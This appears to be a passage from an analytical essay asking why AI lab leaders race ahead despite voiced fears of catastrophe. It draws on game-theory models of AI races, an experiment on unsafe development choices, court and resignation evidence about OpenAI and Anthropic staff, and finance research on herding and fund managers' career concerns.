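On the left, each company does best by doing whatever the other does. Waiting together is stable and better for both, but releasing early together is also stable, and the fear that a rival is about to release can be enough to start the race. Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. If the chance of a flaw were 55 per cent instead of 60, each company would release early regardless of what it expected the other to do.

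On the right, competition makes companies wait too long. Each would rather the other released first, because the one that waits learns from the other's release whether the technology is safe and loses little of the market. So neither releases, and together they earn 14 instead of the 20 they would earn if at least one released.

"Too long" means too long for the companies' combined profits. Choi and colleagues find that society does best when nobody releases early, provided that a catastrophe would do enough harm to everyone else and the two periods count equally. They also find that races become more likely as the head start grows and as the companies' systems become more alike. As the chance of a flaw rises, companies go from racing to waiting too long, and eventually none would release early even if they acted together. Choi and colleagues assume that a company can withdraw an unsafe system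 without further harm, which fits a faulty chatbot better than a system that has escaped its developer's control. Waiting to learn from a rival's release also makes no sense if that release could kill the people who are waiting.

### How much one lab's restraint achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much racing speeds up AI development and how much danger it adds. In its model, three labs go through a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A faster lab has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all three stand to gain. Slower progress leaves more time for safety research.

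When the three labs race, each puts half its computing power into capability research, and they get through the period in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one rule bound all three and maximised their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6 per cent.

Racing labs take 18 months rather than 69 because each counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, and each wants the prize. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) by 0.083, which is 33 times what the three labs would require if they decided together. Competition for the prize accounts for 0.075 of the 0.083. If a lottery awarded the prize instead, the labs would take 55 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 12 per cent. They would also slow down voluntarily if every lab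 published its findings immediately, since none could then get ahead.

In Gan's model, if one lab alone adopted the slow pace, its rivals would cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 per cent. That is a large reduction for one company to achieve, though Gan stresses that it is only 27 per cent of what the common rule achieves. The lab's chance of winning the prize would drop from one in three to about one in a hundred, and its expected payoff would fall by about a fifth, even after counting the better odds of survival. A leader who wanted people to survive for reasons other than her company's value might well accept that loss.

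Most of those 18 points come from Gan's assumption that each lab accounts for a third of the industry's hazard. A lab that nearly stops therefore removes nearly a third of the hazard, even if its rivals carry on unchanged. In the two-lab example, the second release added no danger, so a lab that held back removed none. The disagreement about acting alone is largely about which assumption is closer to the truth, which is a question about AI systems more than about economics.

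The figures are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the racing labs' research share and fitted the strength of competition to it. If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent risk instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 per cent, a reduction of 21 percentage points compared with 69 in the main case. If the full-speed risk is below about 12 per cent, no strength of competition reproduces the assumed racing speed, and the surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median risk estimates of only 5 to 10 per cent.

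### Why rivals may not listen to a warning

A leader who fears the danger could try to persuade rivals to slow down too. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, gives two reasons why this might fail. In the model, two labs each have a private system for detecting danger, and each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. Because they fear losing their place in the race, the labs set too high a threshold of danger for acting, and even compelling warnings don't lead them to act together. The paper calls this a "hysteresis trap". Rivals may also suspect that a lab is exaggerating to slow them down, and sharing only the most alarming evidence makes them more suspicious. A warning is most credible to a rival that is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

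A warning can also cause trouble when rivals believe it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding 2026) models a rival that fully accepts a verified warning and speeds up because of it. Dangerous findings are more common at advanced labs, so a warning suggests that its sender has moved ahead. The labs with the most valuable leads lose the most from being chased, so they keep quiet more often. If a lab's only reason to warn is to make a shared accident less likely, its warnings still reduce expected risk, because it wouldn't issue them otherwise. Subsidies for reporting give labs another reason to warn, so that guarantee can fail.

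When Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding notes that one can't tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

### What people did in an experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people each play a company racing against one other company. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. In every round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player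 in front at the end won a prize of 100, but a winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything. That risk grew with the share of unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

The predictions the researchers registered in advance failed. Players chose unsafe development about as often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent as when it was 60, and their appetite for risk in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices.

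The clearest other pattern in the 2,888 decisions was that players imitated their rivals. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice, those further ahead made slightly more unsafe choices. Each player's risk also fell only on that player, so Fernández Domingos and Han's results don't show whether people would endanger others to keep up.

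A larger study of a different group fits the second explanation better. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents in the United States how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their teenager, with real money at stake. The parents offered over 60 per cent more when they imagined that 80 per cent of other teenagers used AI than when they imagined 20 per cent. Some parents also read that students who had relied on AI later did nearly 20 per cent worse on a reasoning test taken without it. These parents became more pessimistic about AI but offered just as much. They were also more likely to support a world in which no student could use it, with 57 per cent in favour compared with 44 per cent of the other parents. So people can sincerely want everyone to stop while refusing to stop alone, which is what the petitioners at the AI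 labs say about themselves.

### Joining a race can speed it up

Critics can start from Amodei's admission that being ahead accelerates the field. In Gan's calibration, adding a third lab raises the share of computing power that each lab spends on capability research from 11 to 50 per cent. It also shortens the takeoff period from about 28 months to 18 and raises the chance of catastrophe from 53 to 75 per cent. With four or five labs, the chance is 81 per cent.

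By these rough estimates, a Race to the Top would require the third lab to cut the hazard across the whole industry by almost half just to cancel the effect of its own arrival. It would probably have to cut more, because Gan also finds that labs race faster when safety research becomes more productive, which offsets between a quarter and a third of the gain.

Real labs react to news of each other's progress. OpenAI began its push on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours that someone outside the company had made a breakthrough, according to a company account that Ding cites. Amodei believes that a company run as Anthropic's founders intended could leave the world safer than it would be without it. This claim is hard to check because nobody can observe the industry without Anthropic in it.

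### Everyone can say that someone worse would do it

Every competitor can reason the same way. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes hypothetical officials who accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI because falling behind a rival seems unacceptable. If several powers reason like this, the result is "global Russian roulette". If five competitors each accept an independent 10 per cent risk, the combined risk is 41 per cent, far more than any of them accepted.

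The argument that "someone worse would do it" may be true for the most careful lab, but it can't be true for all of them, and every leader has reasons to think hers is the most careful. A fair test is whether she would accept the argument from a rival who offered the same evidence.

The argument also holds only if a rival would carry on. For many people in the American industry that rival is China, and Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that the contest with China isn't a race and isn't worth running. If they are right, the remaining rivals are mostly a few American companies, and one government could slow them all down together.

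### The argument suits the people who make it

A leader who accepts this reasoning can warn about the risks and still keep her company, wealth and influence. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic urged an industry-wide pause just as it was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Outlook Business quotes David Sacks, who complained that Anthropic warns of disaster and then races ahead. It also quotes Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, who thinks Anthropic wanted people "to talk about an option they don't actually plan to take".

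People who benefit from a conclusion can still be right about it. The two-lab example applies equally to frightened and greedy leaders, so outsiders have to look for choices that the two would make differently. A leader whose rivals are all that keep her from slowing down should welcome a rule that binds everyone, even if her company would lose its lead, while one who wants an excuse should prefer conditions that nobody is likely to meet.

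Anthropic's promise in June fits both descriptions, because the systems it depends on for verifying a pause don't yet exist, so it requires no sacrifice from the company for now. Its decision to admit outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals is better evidence of sincerity, though a lab can admit evaluators and keep building as fast as before.

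## Third explanation: the doubts are weaker than they sound

The first two explanations assume that a leader is as afraid as she sounds, and give reasons why she doesn't act on her fear. But if the fear is small, or something else outweighs it, her behavior needs little explanation. She might be sincere and still expect AI to do more good than harm. She might have talked herself out of an old fear, or felt reassured when well-informed rivals went ahead. Or she might exaggerate her fear for an audience, which is the only one of these cases in which she misleads anyone.

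### Warnings that help to sell

A warning that a product could end the world is also a claim that the product is extremely powerful, which some investors may like to hear. Warnings can also lead to rules that favor the company that gave the warning. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that all of Amodei's proposals for pacing benefit Anthropic. Amodei wants the government to require the whole industry to adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already has. Such a rule would cost Anthropic little, while its rivals would have to pay to catch up.

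Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he writes, but complains that Amodei puts his commercial ambitions first: "He is not worried enough to delay going public."

The warnings also had a commercial cost. Martin reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI shares fell in the days after Amodei and his rivals called for a slowdown, and Anthropic was about to sell shares of its own. This counts against the idea that the warnings were advertising aimed at investors. It counts less against the regulatory motive, because a company might accept a brief fall in share prices to get favourable rules later. If either motive fully explained the warnings, leaders would be calmer in private than in public.

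### A risk worth taking

A leader may believe in the danger and accept it. Suppose AI will bring either a benefit *B* or, with probability *p*, a catastrophe with a loss of *L*. Building it is better than never building it if (1 − *p*) × *B* is greater than *p* × *L*. At the 10 per cent end of Amodei's range, the benefit only has to exceed a ninth of the loss, and at the 25 per cent end, a third. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases could reasonably think the benefit is large enough.

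But the labs could also build AI later, rather than now or never. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that AI would prevent every death from the day it was finished, so that a year's delay would mean 60 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. A year's delay would therefore save lives on average if it reduced the risk by more than three quarters of a percentage point, for example from 10 per cent to 9 per cent.

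Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If so, weighing benefits against harms favours waiting, and his reason for not waiting on his own must be that rivals wouldn't wait either.

Altman rejects the trade, at least in public. He told Fortune that OpenAI "will not put the world in harm's way to get there", and that it shouldn't train or release a model without a credible case that people can control and monitor it. That may be his real view, but a leader who privately accepted a 5 per cent risk on everyone's behalf would have good reason to keep quiet, since the people bearing the risk never agreed to it. Such a leader also stands to gain more than they do if things go well, so a bet that is bad for them could still be good for her.

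### Talking oneself into comfort

In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou modelled how whole groups can come to ignore bad news. People in his model suffer from dreading a disaster as well as from the disaster itself, so they have a reason to forget warnings or explain them away. Doing so makes them feel better now but leads them to make worse decisions later.

Suppose Nadia works at a lab and sees an alarming test result. If she ignores it, she will make worse decisions about her own life, which will leave her 8 points worse off. If she faces it, she will live with dread, which leaves her 0.3 points worse off for every point of loss she expects. When her colleagues take the result seriously, they fix most of the problem and she expects a loss of 10 points. She then loses only 3 points to dread, less than the 8 she would lose by ignoring the result, so she faces it. When her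 colleagues ignore it, she expects a loss of 50 points and would lose 15 to dread, so she ignores it too.

Her colleagues' denial has made the truth more frightening and so harder for Nadia to face, though nobody has offered her an argument. Bénabou calls this "mutually assured delusion". Denial spreads this way when it harms other people and tends to limit itself when it benefits them. It also spreads down a hierarchy, because a boss's mistakes hurt her staff more than theirs hurt her.

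AI catastrophes fit these conditions well, since one lab's denial endangers people at all the others. But a worried person can admit to a 10 per cent chance of extinction and still feel comfortable if she also believes that her own work reduces it, or that someone else would build the technology anyway. Martin sees a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if people can invent something, somebody eventually will. Similarly, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) that there sometimes seemed to be excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, and that this can help people justify pushing ahead.

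Some of the people who give the second explanation may therefore hold it for the reasons Bénabou describes, whether or not it is correct.

### Learning from rivals who go ahead

Rivals' behaviour can also reassure a leader for good reasons, as in an information cascade. Suppose Helen runs a lab, and every lab has a research team whose verdict on the next system is right 70 per cent of the time. At first she thinks the system is as likely to be safe as too dangerous to build. Her team reports that it is too dangerous, so she raises her estimate of that chance to 70 per cent. Then two rivals go ahead. If each did so only because its own team had found the system safe, the two findings outweigh her team's, and she should lower her estimate to 30 per cent.

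Now suppose competition is so fierce that a lab whose team reports danger goes ahead anyway four times out of five. Helen can then infer little from her rivals' decisions, so her estimate should fall only from 70 to 66 per cent.

A leader therefore can't rely fully on both arguments. The more certain she is that her rivals would go ahead whatever they found, the less their going ahead should reassure her. On safety risk, she can also consider what her rivals say. Martin reports that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei's essay within 24 hours, which should make her more worried.

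Learning from rivals is more plausible for financial risk. Meta's executives can't see Google's order book, but if Google keeps building data centres, it may well have customers waiting to use them.

### What mortgage insiders did with their own homes

Public statements don't show how strong a doubt is, so economists have looked at what people did with their own money in an earlier boom. After the American housing crash of 2007 to 2009, many people believed that Wall Street had sold mortgage investments while knowing that house prices were a bubble. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by looking at the homes that Wall Street's mortgage specialists bought and sold.

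A home is usually a large part of a family's wealth, and employers have no say in when their employees buy or sell one. A manager who expected a crash might keep selling mortgage investments to earn her bonus, but she would have no reason to buy a holiday house.

Cheng and colleagues studied 400 mid-level managers in securitisation, the business of bundling mortgages into investments. They drew the names from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006. Most of the managers were vice presidents or managing directors at firms such as Lehman Brothers, Countrywide and Citigroup. The economists used public records to trace every home each manager had owned between 2000 and 2010.

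They did the same for two groups of 400 people with no special knowledge of housing. One group consisted of analysts who covered large listed companies other than housebuilders. These analysts worked for similar financial firms and also earned more during the boom. The other consisted of lawyers who didn't practise property law, matched to the managers by age and location.

If the managers had known what was coming, they should have sold homes in 2004–2006, or at least not bought more. The table gives figures for 2005, near the height of the boom, and the effect of each group's trading over the whole period. That effect is the return on the group's housing portfolios (homes plus an assumed cash account) minus the return they would have earned by keeping the homes they owned in 2000.

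| | Securitisation managers | Analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second homes bought and moves to dearer homes in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Homes sold without a replacement in 2005, per 100 homeowners | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Effect of trading on return, 2000–2010, in percentage points | −3.8 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The managers bought more and sold less. After adjusting for age and for whether people already owned several homes, Cheng and colleagues found that the managers made 6.8 more purchases per 100 homeowners than the analysts in 2005, which is very unlikely to be chance. The gap with the lawyers was 3.7 and could have been chance. The gap with the analysts was widest where the bubble was biggest. In 2004–2005, the managers made about 22 more purchases per 100 homeowners a year than the analysts in southern California, compared with about 5 more in the New York area,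 though the California figure is based on only 52 people.

With the same kind of adjustment, the managers' trading cost them 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts' did. The managers who created and sold mortgage investments, whom the public most suspected of knowing, did 6 percentage points worse than the managers who bought them. Staff at the firms whose shares fared worst in the crisis also did worse with their own homes than staff at the firms whose shares fared best.

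Bonuses could explain some of the buying. The average income that managers stated when they bought a home rose from $246,000 before the boom to $339,000 during it. But managers who knew the bonuses would stop should have bought cheaper homes relative to their income. Instead, the average price rose from 3.2 to 3.4 times income, and the comparison groups showed similar increases. The managers also kept borrowing about 80 per cent of the price, so they don't seem to have been leaving the risk to their lenders.

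These results make it hard to believe that the typical insider knew. Lawsuits uncovered emails in which people in the business called their own products garbage, but a few emails can't establish what hundreds of managers believed. The findings also weaken the case that reputational herding explains that boom, because the theory assumes that managers privately doubt the investment, and these managers were making the same bet with their own savings.

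The study has limits. A manager might have thought that loans to poor borrowers were bad while expecting prices in her own suburb to hold up. Cheng and colleagues couldn't see whether anyone had hedged by betting against housing shares, and they didn't study chief executives. They also couldn't tell why the managers were wrong. Groupthink is one possible reason, and bonuses may have shaped the managers' beliefs as well as their actions. Perhaps nobody could have identified the bubble from the information available, though a preliminary draft, *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* by Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012), gives a little evidence against this. It found that property lawyers did better with their own homes than the managers did.

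### The same test is harder to run on AI

For financial risk, the nearest equivalent to a home is the shares that AI staff hold in their own companies, but many staff can't sell when they want to. *I'm just stuck* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Andrew Ho left OpenAI after eight months because he had concluded that AI labs were greatly overvalued, yet he still had $700,000 of OpenAI equity. Someone who saw only his holdings would have wrongly thought he was optimistic about the company's value.

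Beliefs about safety risk are even harder to test, because nobody can sell her exposure to a catastrophe. A person who expects a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade has reason to value her retirement savings about a tenth less, but that would hardly show in her bank records, and she would still want a house. The best remaining evidence is what people wrote in private, what they said under oath, and what they gave up.

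### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

Much of the private evidence about OpenAI comes from a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early funder, filed in February 2024, alleging that the company had abandoned its non-profit mission. According to the news site Sources, the evidence unsealed before the trial ran to thousands of pages and included partial depositions of Altman, his co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, and two former directors who helped dismiss Altman in 2023. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

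On 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. So Altman was already giving the second explanation in private months before OpenAI existed, when he had no AI lab to defend. But in the same email he asked whether Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk was a possible backer and worried about Google, so the email was also a sales pitch.

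A month later Altman suggested paying researchers in Y Combinator shares, so that their gains wouldn't depend on what they built. He wrote that this should remove some of the conflict of interest. OpenAI later gave its staff equity in the company itself, as Ho's holding shows. The email is good evidence that Altman took the incentive problem seriously in 2015, but not that he still does.

Altman's co-founders were also unsure of his motives. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever told him by email that they didn't understand his "cost function" (what he was trying to achieve) and asked whether artificial general intelligence was truly his main motivation. In the same exchange, they told Musk that they wanted to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", so their fear of misused AI was more than a public pose and was partly about who would control the technology.

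In his personal notes from that month, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", as quoted by Fortune (2026). The judge cited his notes when she refused to dismiss the case, according to The Next Web. The notes show that Brockman wanted to be rich, but he could also have been afraid of AI.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, gave sworn testimony that bears more directly on safety. She said Altman had once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). If her account is right, it is a reason to give less weight to Altman's public assurances. But it doesn't show how dangerous he thought AI was, because he might have considered that model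 harmless and the review a formality.

The documents are evidence against the idea that OpenAI's founders invented their fears to sell a product, since the founders discussed the dangers before they had one. But the documents can't establish what any of these people believe now. Most of the emails are about a decade old, and their writers have since become far richer and seen far more capable AI.

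### What staff say and what one of them gave up

On 8 September 2026 Coxon, who worked on the early stage of training AI models, announced that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He said the safety work was inadequate given the pressure on it, but he didn't call it fake. He also said that colleagues who could see the hazards carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

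He told Mills that he had been at Anthropic for four months. The headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) says three years, but that was his total at the two companies. Anthropic's shares vest (become an employee's own) after six months, so he left with none, just as the company was preparing to go public. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the race would force it to cut corners later.

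Giving up those shares is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, and it is hard to explain as marketing. He kept his OpenAI equity, though a warning about both companies could hardly raise its value. But the people who resign over a danger are likely to be the ones who fear it most. Coxon's claim that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade was about colleagues who had chosen to stay.

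One of those colleagues, Evan Hubinger, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

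Hubinger's reply is strong evidence against the idea that these warnings are advertising, because a company gains little when its own safety lead says it has no plan. The reply also suggests that he, at least, is not simply in denial. But his estimate is a personal judgment, and it is higher than the medians in the surveys Gan cites. People who choose to work on a danger also tend to rate the risk as high.

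Stanciuc calls Hubinger an executive, but Hubinger runs a field of research, not the company, and his beliefs don't prove what Amodei believes. Their stated figures do roughly agree, so there is no sign here that Amodei, the chief executive, is frightening the public with odds his own experts would dismiss. However, Amodei's range is for a catastrophe, while Hubinger's figure is for the narrower and more extreme claim that everyone will die within ten years.

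The petition that lab employees signed in the summer suggests that such worries extend well beyond two people at Anthropic. But its signatories were self-selected, and they were asked to support a policy, not to estimate a probability. An anonymous survey of a random sample of lab staff would be much better evidence, particularly if it included people who don't work on safety and asked respondents what they thought their executives believed.

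### Telling the three explanations apart

Better evidence could come from watching what leaders and investors do when their circumstances change. The table shows what to expect if each explanation is the main one.

The last column applies only to financial risk. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe can sensibly buy AI shares, because they may pay well in every future she survives. Even for financial risk, the column is an imperfect test, since investors may buy into a boom they distrust to avoid being poorer than their neighbours. The securitisation managers, who bought homes with their own money at the height of the housing boom, fit the bottom row.

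| Main explanation | Nobody can dismiss them | A rule binds their rivals too | Only their own money is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are judged against peers | They hold back more | They hold back, since nobody falls behind | They follow their doubts and invest little |
| Slowing down alone does not help | They go ahead as before | They hold back and support the rule | They follow their doubts and invest little |
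| Their doubts are weaker than they sound | They go ahead as before | They go as fast as the rule allows | They invest heavily |

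## Do fund managers go against their own views when judged against peers?

Fund managers offer the best test of the first explanation. Researchers can see what managers hold, how they perform and whether they keep their jobs, and there are enough managers to compare those with secure careers to those without. If managers conform because they fear being wrong alone, the ones who are easiest to fire should stay closest to their peers. Several studies find that they do, though the differences are small. It is much harder to find out whether those managers privately disagreed with their peers.

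### Counting managers who trade together

*The impact of institutional trading on stock prices* (Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny, 1992) introduced the standard measure of herding. It covers 341 money managers who ran 769 American pension funds between 1985 and 1989. For each share and quarter, it counts how many of the managers who traded the share were buying and how many were selling. These managers competed for the same clients and were all evaluated by one company, so they were a good sample in which to look for effects of peer pressure.

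Suppose half of all the managers' trades in a quarter are purchases. If 100 managers trade a particular share and 70 of them buy it, that share is 20 percentage points away from an even split. Luck could explain part of the gap, since the share of heads in 100 coin tosses misses 50% by about 4 points on average. The measure therefore subtracts 4 and gives the share a score of 16. With only ten managers, it would subtract 12, because luck produces a larger average gap in a smaller group. A score of zero means the managers traded as if they were acting independently.

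The average score was 2.7, which means that in a typical quarter about 53 managers in 100 traded a share in one direction and 47 in the other. The median score was only 0.1. These low scores surprised Lakonishok and colleagues. They also found that what other managers did with a share explained less than 1 per cent of the variation in whether a randomly chosen manager bought or sold it. The score reached 6.1 among the smallest fifth of companies, which pension funds hardly traded, and was 1.6 among the largest fifth, where most of the money was.

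*Mutual Fund Herding and the Impact on Stock Prices* (Wermers, 1999) applied the same measure to nearly every American mutual fund that held shares between 1975 and 1994. The average score was 3.4 for shares that at least five funds had traded. Aggressive growth funds scored 4.0, compared with 1.6 for growth and income funds. Scores were again highest for shares in small companies. Growth funds invest in companies whose future earnings are hard to predict, and managers who know little have more reason to look at what others are doing.

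These scores can miss a lot of conformity. They count only trades, so they leave out a sceptic who already holds the benchmark's weight in technology shares and keeps it because she is afraid to sell. The measure also compares each share with the average share, so all the scores could stay at zero even if every manager rushed into the stock market at once. Lakonishok and colleagues acknowledged that they could say nothing about herding of that kind. Bikhchandani and Sharma add that the measure counts how many managers buy and sell but ignores how much they trade. If 50 managers buy huge amounts of a share from the public while another 50 each sell a little, the measure records no herding.

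The measure also picks up spurious herding, such as when interest rates rise suddenly and many managers sell shares for the same good reason. Bikhchandani and Sharma doubt that managers can copy each other's trades in single shares, because they seldom learn about them soon enough. They would look for copying across whole industries or countries instead. Lakonishok and colleagues had already tried this with industries, treating each one as a single share, and got a score of only 1.3.

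So a low score doesn't show that managers followed their own views, and a high one wouldn't show that they betrayed them.

### What happens to prices afterwards

Later price movements partly indicate why managers traded together. If they bought a share because they had good information about the company, its price should rise and stay up. If they bought it to look like their peers, they may have pushed the price above what the share was worth, in which case it should eventually fall.

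Wermers found that shares mutual funds bought in herds did 4 per cent better over the next six months than shares they sold in herds, with no sign of a later reversal. He concluded that the herds were acting on information, and counted this against the reputational theory. Most of the difference came from small companies and from shares doing badly after funds sold them.

But six months may be too short. Dasgupta, Prat and Verardo (2011), in *Institutional Trade Persistence and Long-Term Equity Returns*, studied shares that American institutions had kept buying, or kept selling, for several quarters in a row. Their data covered 1983 to 2004, with about 1,100 institutions in an average quarter. Over holding periods of two years or more, shares that institutions had sold for three quarters running later beat those they had bought for three quarters running by 0.15 to 0.22 percentage points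 a month, or roughly 2 to 2.5 per cent a year, after adjusting for other known influences on returns. The gap was nearly twice as large from 1994 onwards, but the researchers found no reliable gap on average in the first half of the period.

A companion paper, *The Price Impact of Institutional Herding* (Dasgupta, Prat and Verardo, 2010), sets out a model in which both findings hold. Several fund managers have already bought a share, and the next one must decide what to do. If her own information about the company is positive, buying also makes her look as able as the others, so she will pay more than she thinks the share is worth. The manager after her does the same, and the price keeps climbing for a while, then falls when the truth about the company comes out. A manager with negative information thinks she should sell, but selling would make her look like the one who got it wrong, so she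 neither buys nor sells. Traders who use their own firm's money don't have this worry, so they sell when their information is negative.

Jean-Claude Trichet, then governor of the Bank of France, complained about the behavior in this model in 2001, when he said some investors had concluded that "it is better to be wrong along with everybody else". But the reversals have other possible causes. Dasgupta and colleagues mention that institutions might be trading on stale news, or with company insiders who know more than they do. The reversals were also concentrated among the smaller companies on the market, so they are weak evidence about why anyone holds Microsoft or Nvidia, two of the largest.

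### Who loses their job for being different

Chevalier and Ellison, in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (1999), examined the source of the pressure by studying which managers lost their jobs. Their sample was 453 managers who each ran an American growth or growth-and-income fund alone at the start of 1992, 1993 or 1994. They counted a manager as dismissed if, a year later, she no longer ran the fund and either managed less money elsewhere or no longer appeared in the records. By this measure, 15.5 per cent of managers were dismissed each year. Some must have left by choice, but those who disappeared from the records had performed worst of all beforehand, which suggests that most did not go on to something better.

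Poor results raised the chance of dismissal more for younger managers. A risk-adjusted return ten percentage points below the market raised it by about 7 points for a manager of average age, about 44, and by 14 points for one ten years younger. Among managers under 45, each point below the market raised the chance of dismissal by 1.7 points, while each point above the market lowered it by only 0.3 points.

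A 35-year-old manager might be considering a bet that will put her either five points ahead of the market or five points behind it. By these estimates, losing would raise her chance of dismissal by 8.6 percentage points, and winning would lower it by 1.6. She would have to be about 84 per cent sure of winning before the bet made her job safer, although her clients would beat the market on average even if she were only 51 per cent sure.

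Chevalier and Ellison then compared managers with the same results but different portfolios. They scored each fund on how far its mix of industries was from the average for similar funds. A fund with 14 percentage points more of its portfolio in one industry than its peers, and 14 points less in another, would get a typical score. The table shows what happened to managers whose funds were one standard deviation more unusual than that, equivalent to a gap of about 22 points each way.

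| Extra chance of dismissal for an unusual mix of industries, in percentage points | Manager trails the market | Manager beats the market |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 35 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| Aged 45 | 2.7 | 0.4 |

Only the figures for managers who trailed the market are clearly distinguishable from chance. They support the central assumption of Scharfstein and Stein's model, that employers punish a manager more for being wrong alone than for being wrong along with others. The other column shows no sign that employers reward a young manager for being right alone.

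Younger managers behaved as if they knew this. A manager ten years younger than average held an industry mix about 11 per cent closer to that of her peers. The difference was real but small, and most of the variation between funds was unrelated to age.

An employer can also have an honest reason to punish an unusual portfolio. A company that sells a "growth fund" has promised its customers a certain kind of investment, and they may be angry to find something else in it. Jeff Vinik, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund, put nearly 40 per cent of it into technology shares in 1995 and beat four fifths of growth funds. In early 1996 he cut technology to under 4 per cent and raised bonds and short-term investments to about 30 per cent, telling the fund's investors that it was critical not to be part of the herd. People who had bought the fund to own shares had some grounds for complaint. Shares kept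 rising, the fund fell behind, and within months he had left. Chevalier and Ellison cite a *New York Times* analysis that blamed his departure more on how he had fallen behind than on the shortfall itself.

Investors' withdrawals also put pressure on fund managers. In one of Chevalier and Ellison's estimates, replacing the manager after a bad year cut withdrawals roughly in half. A fund company may therefore gain from dismissing a manager even if it thinks she was unlucky.

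### Analysts, who have to publish an opinion

A young manager who stays close to her peers may be suppressing a view, or she may not have a strong one. Analysts come closer to putting their views on record, because they publish forecasts of companies' earnings. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs for inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them for bold forecasts, meaning ones far from the consensus, even when those forecasts were no less accurate. Inexperienced analysts also stayed closer to the consensus, published later and revised their forecasts more often, as one would expect if they were waiting to see what others forecast.

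Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had been accurate before, had more experience and worked for larger brokerages. This fits the theory that a good reputation makes it safer to differ from other analysts. It also fits the simpler explanation that these analysts know more and so have more of their own information to add.

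The average analyst, however, doesn't seem to be hiding her opinion. Chen and Jiang estimated in *Analysts’ Weighting of Private and Public Information* that analysts gave more weight to what they alone knew than they should have to make the best forecast. If fear of standing out governed the whole profession, analysts would have given it too little weight.

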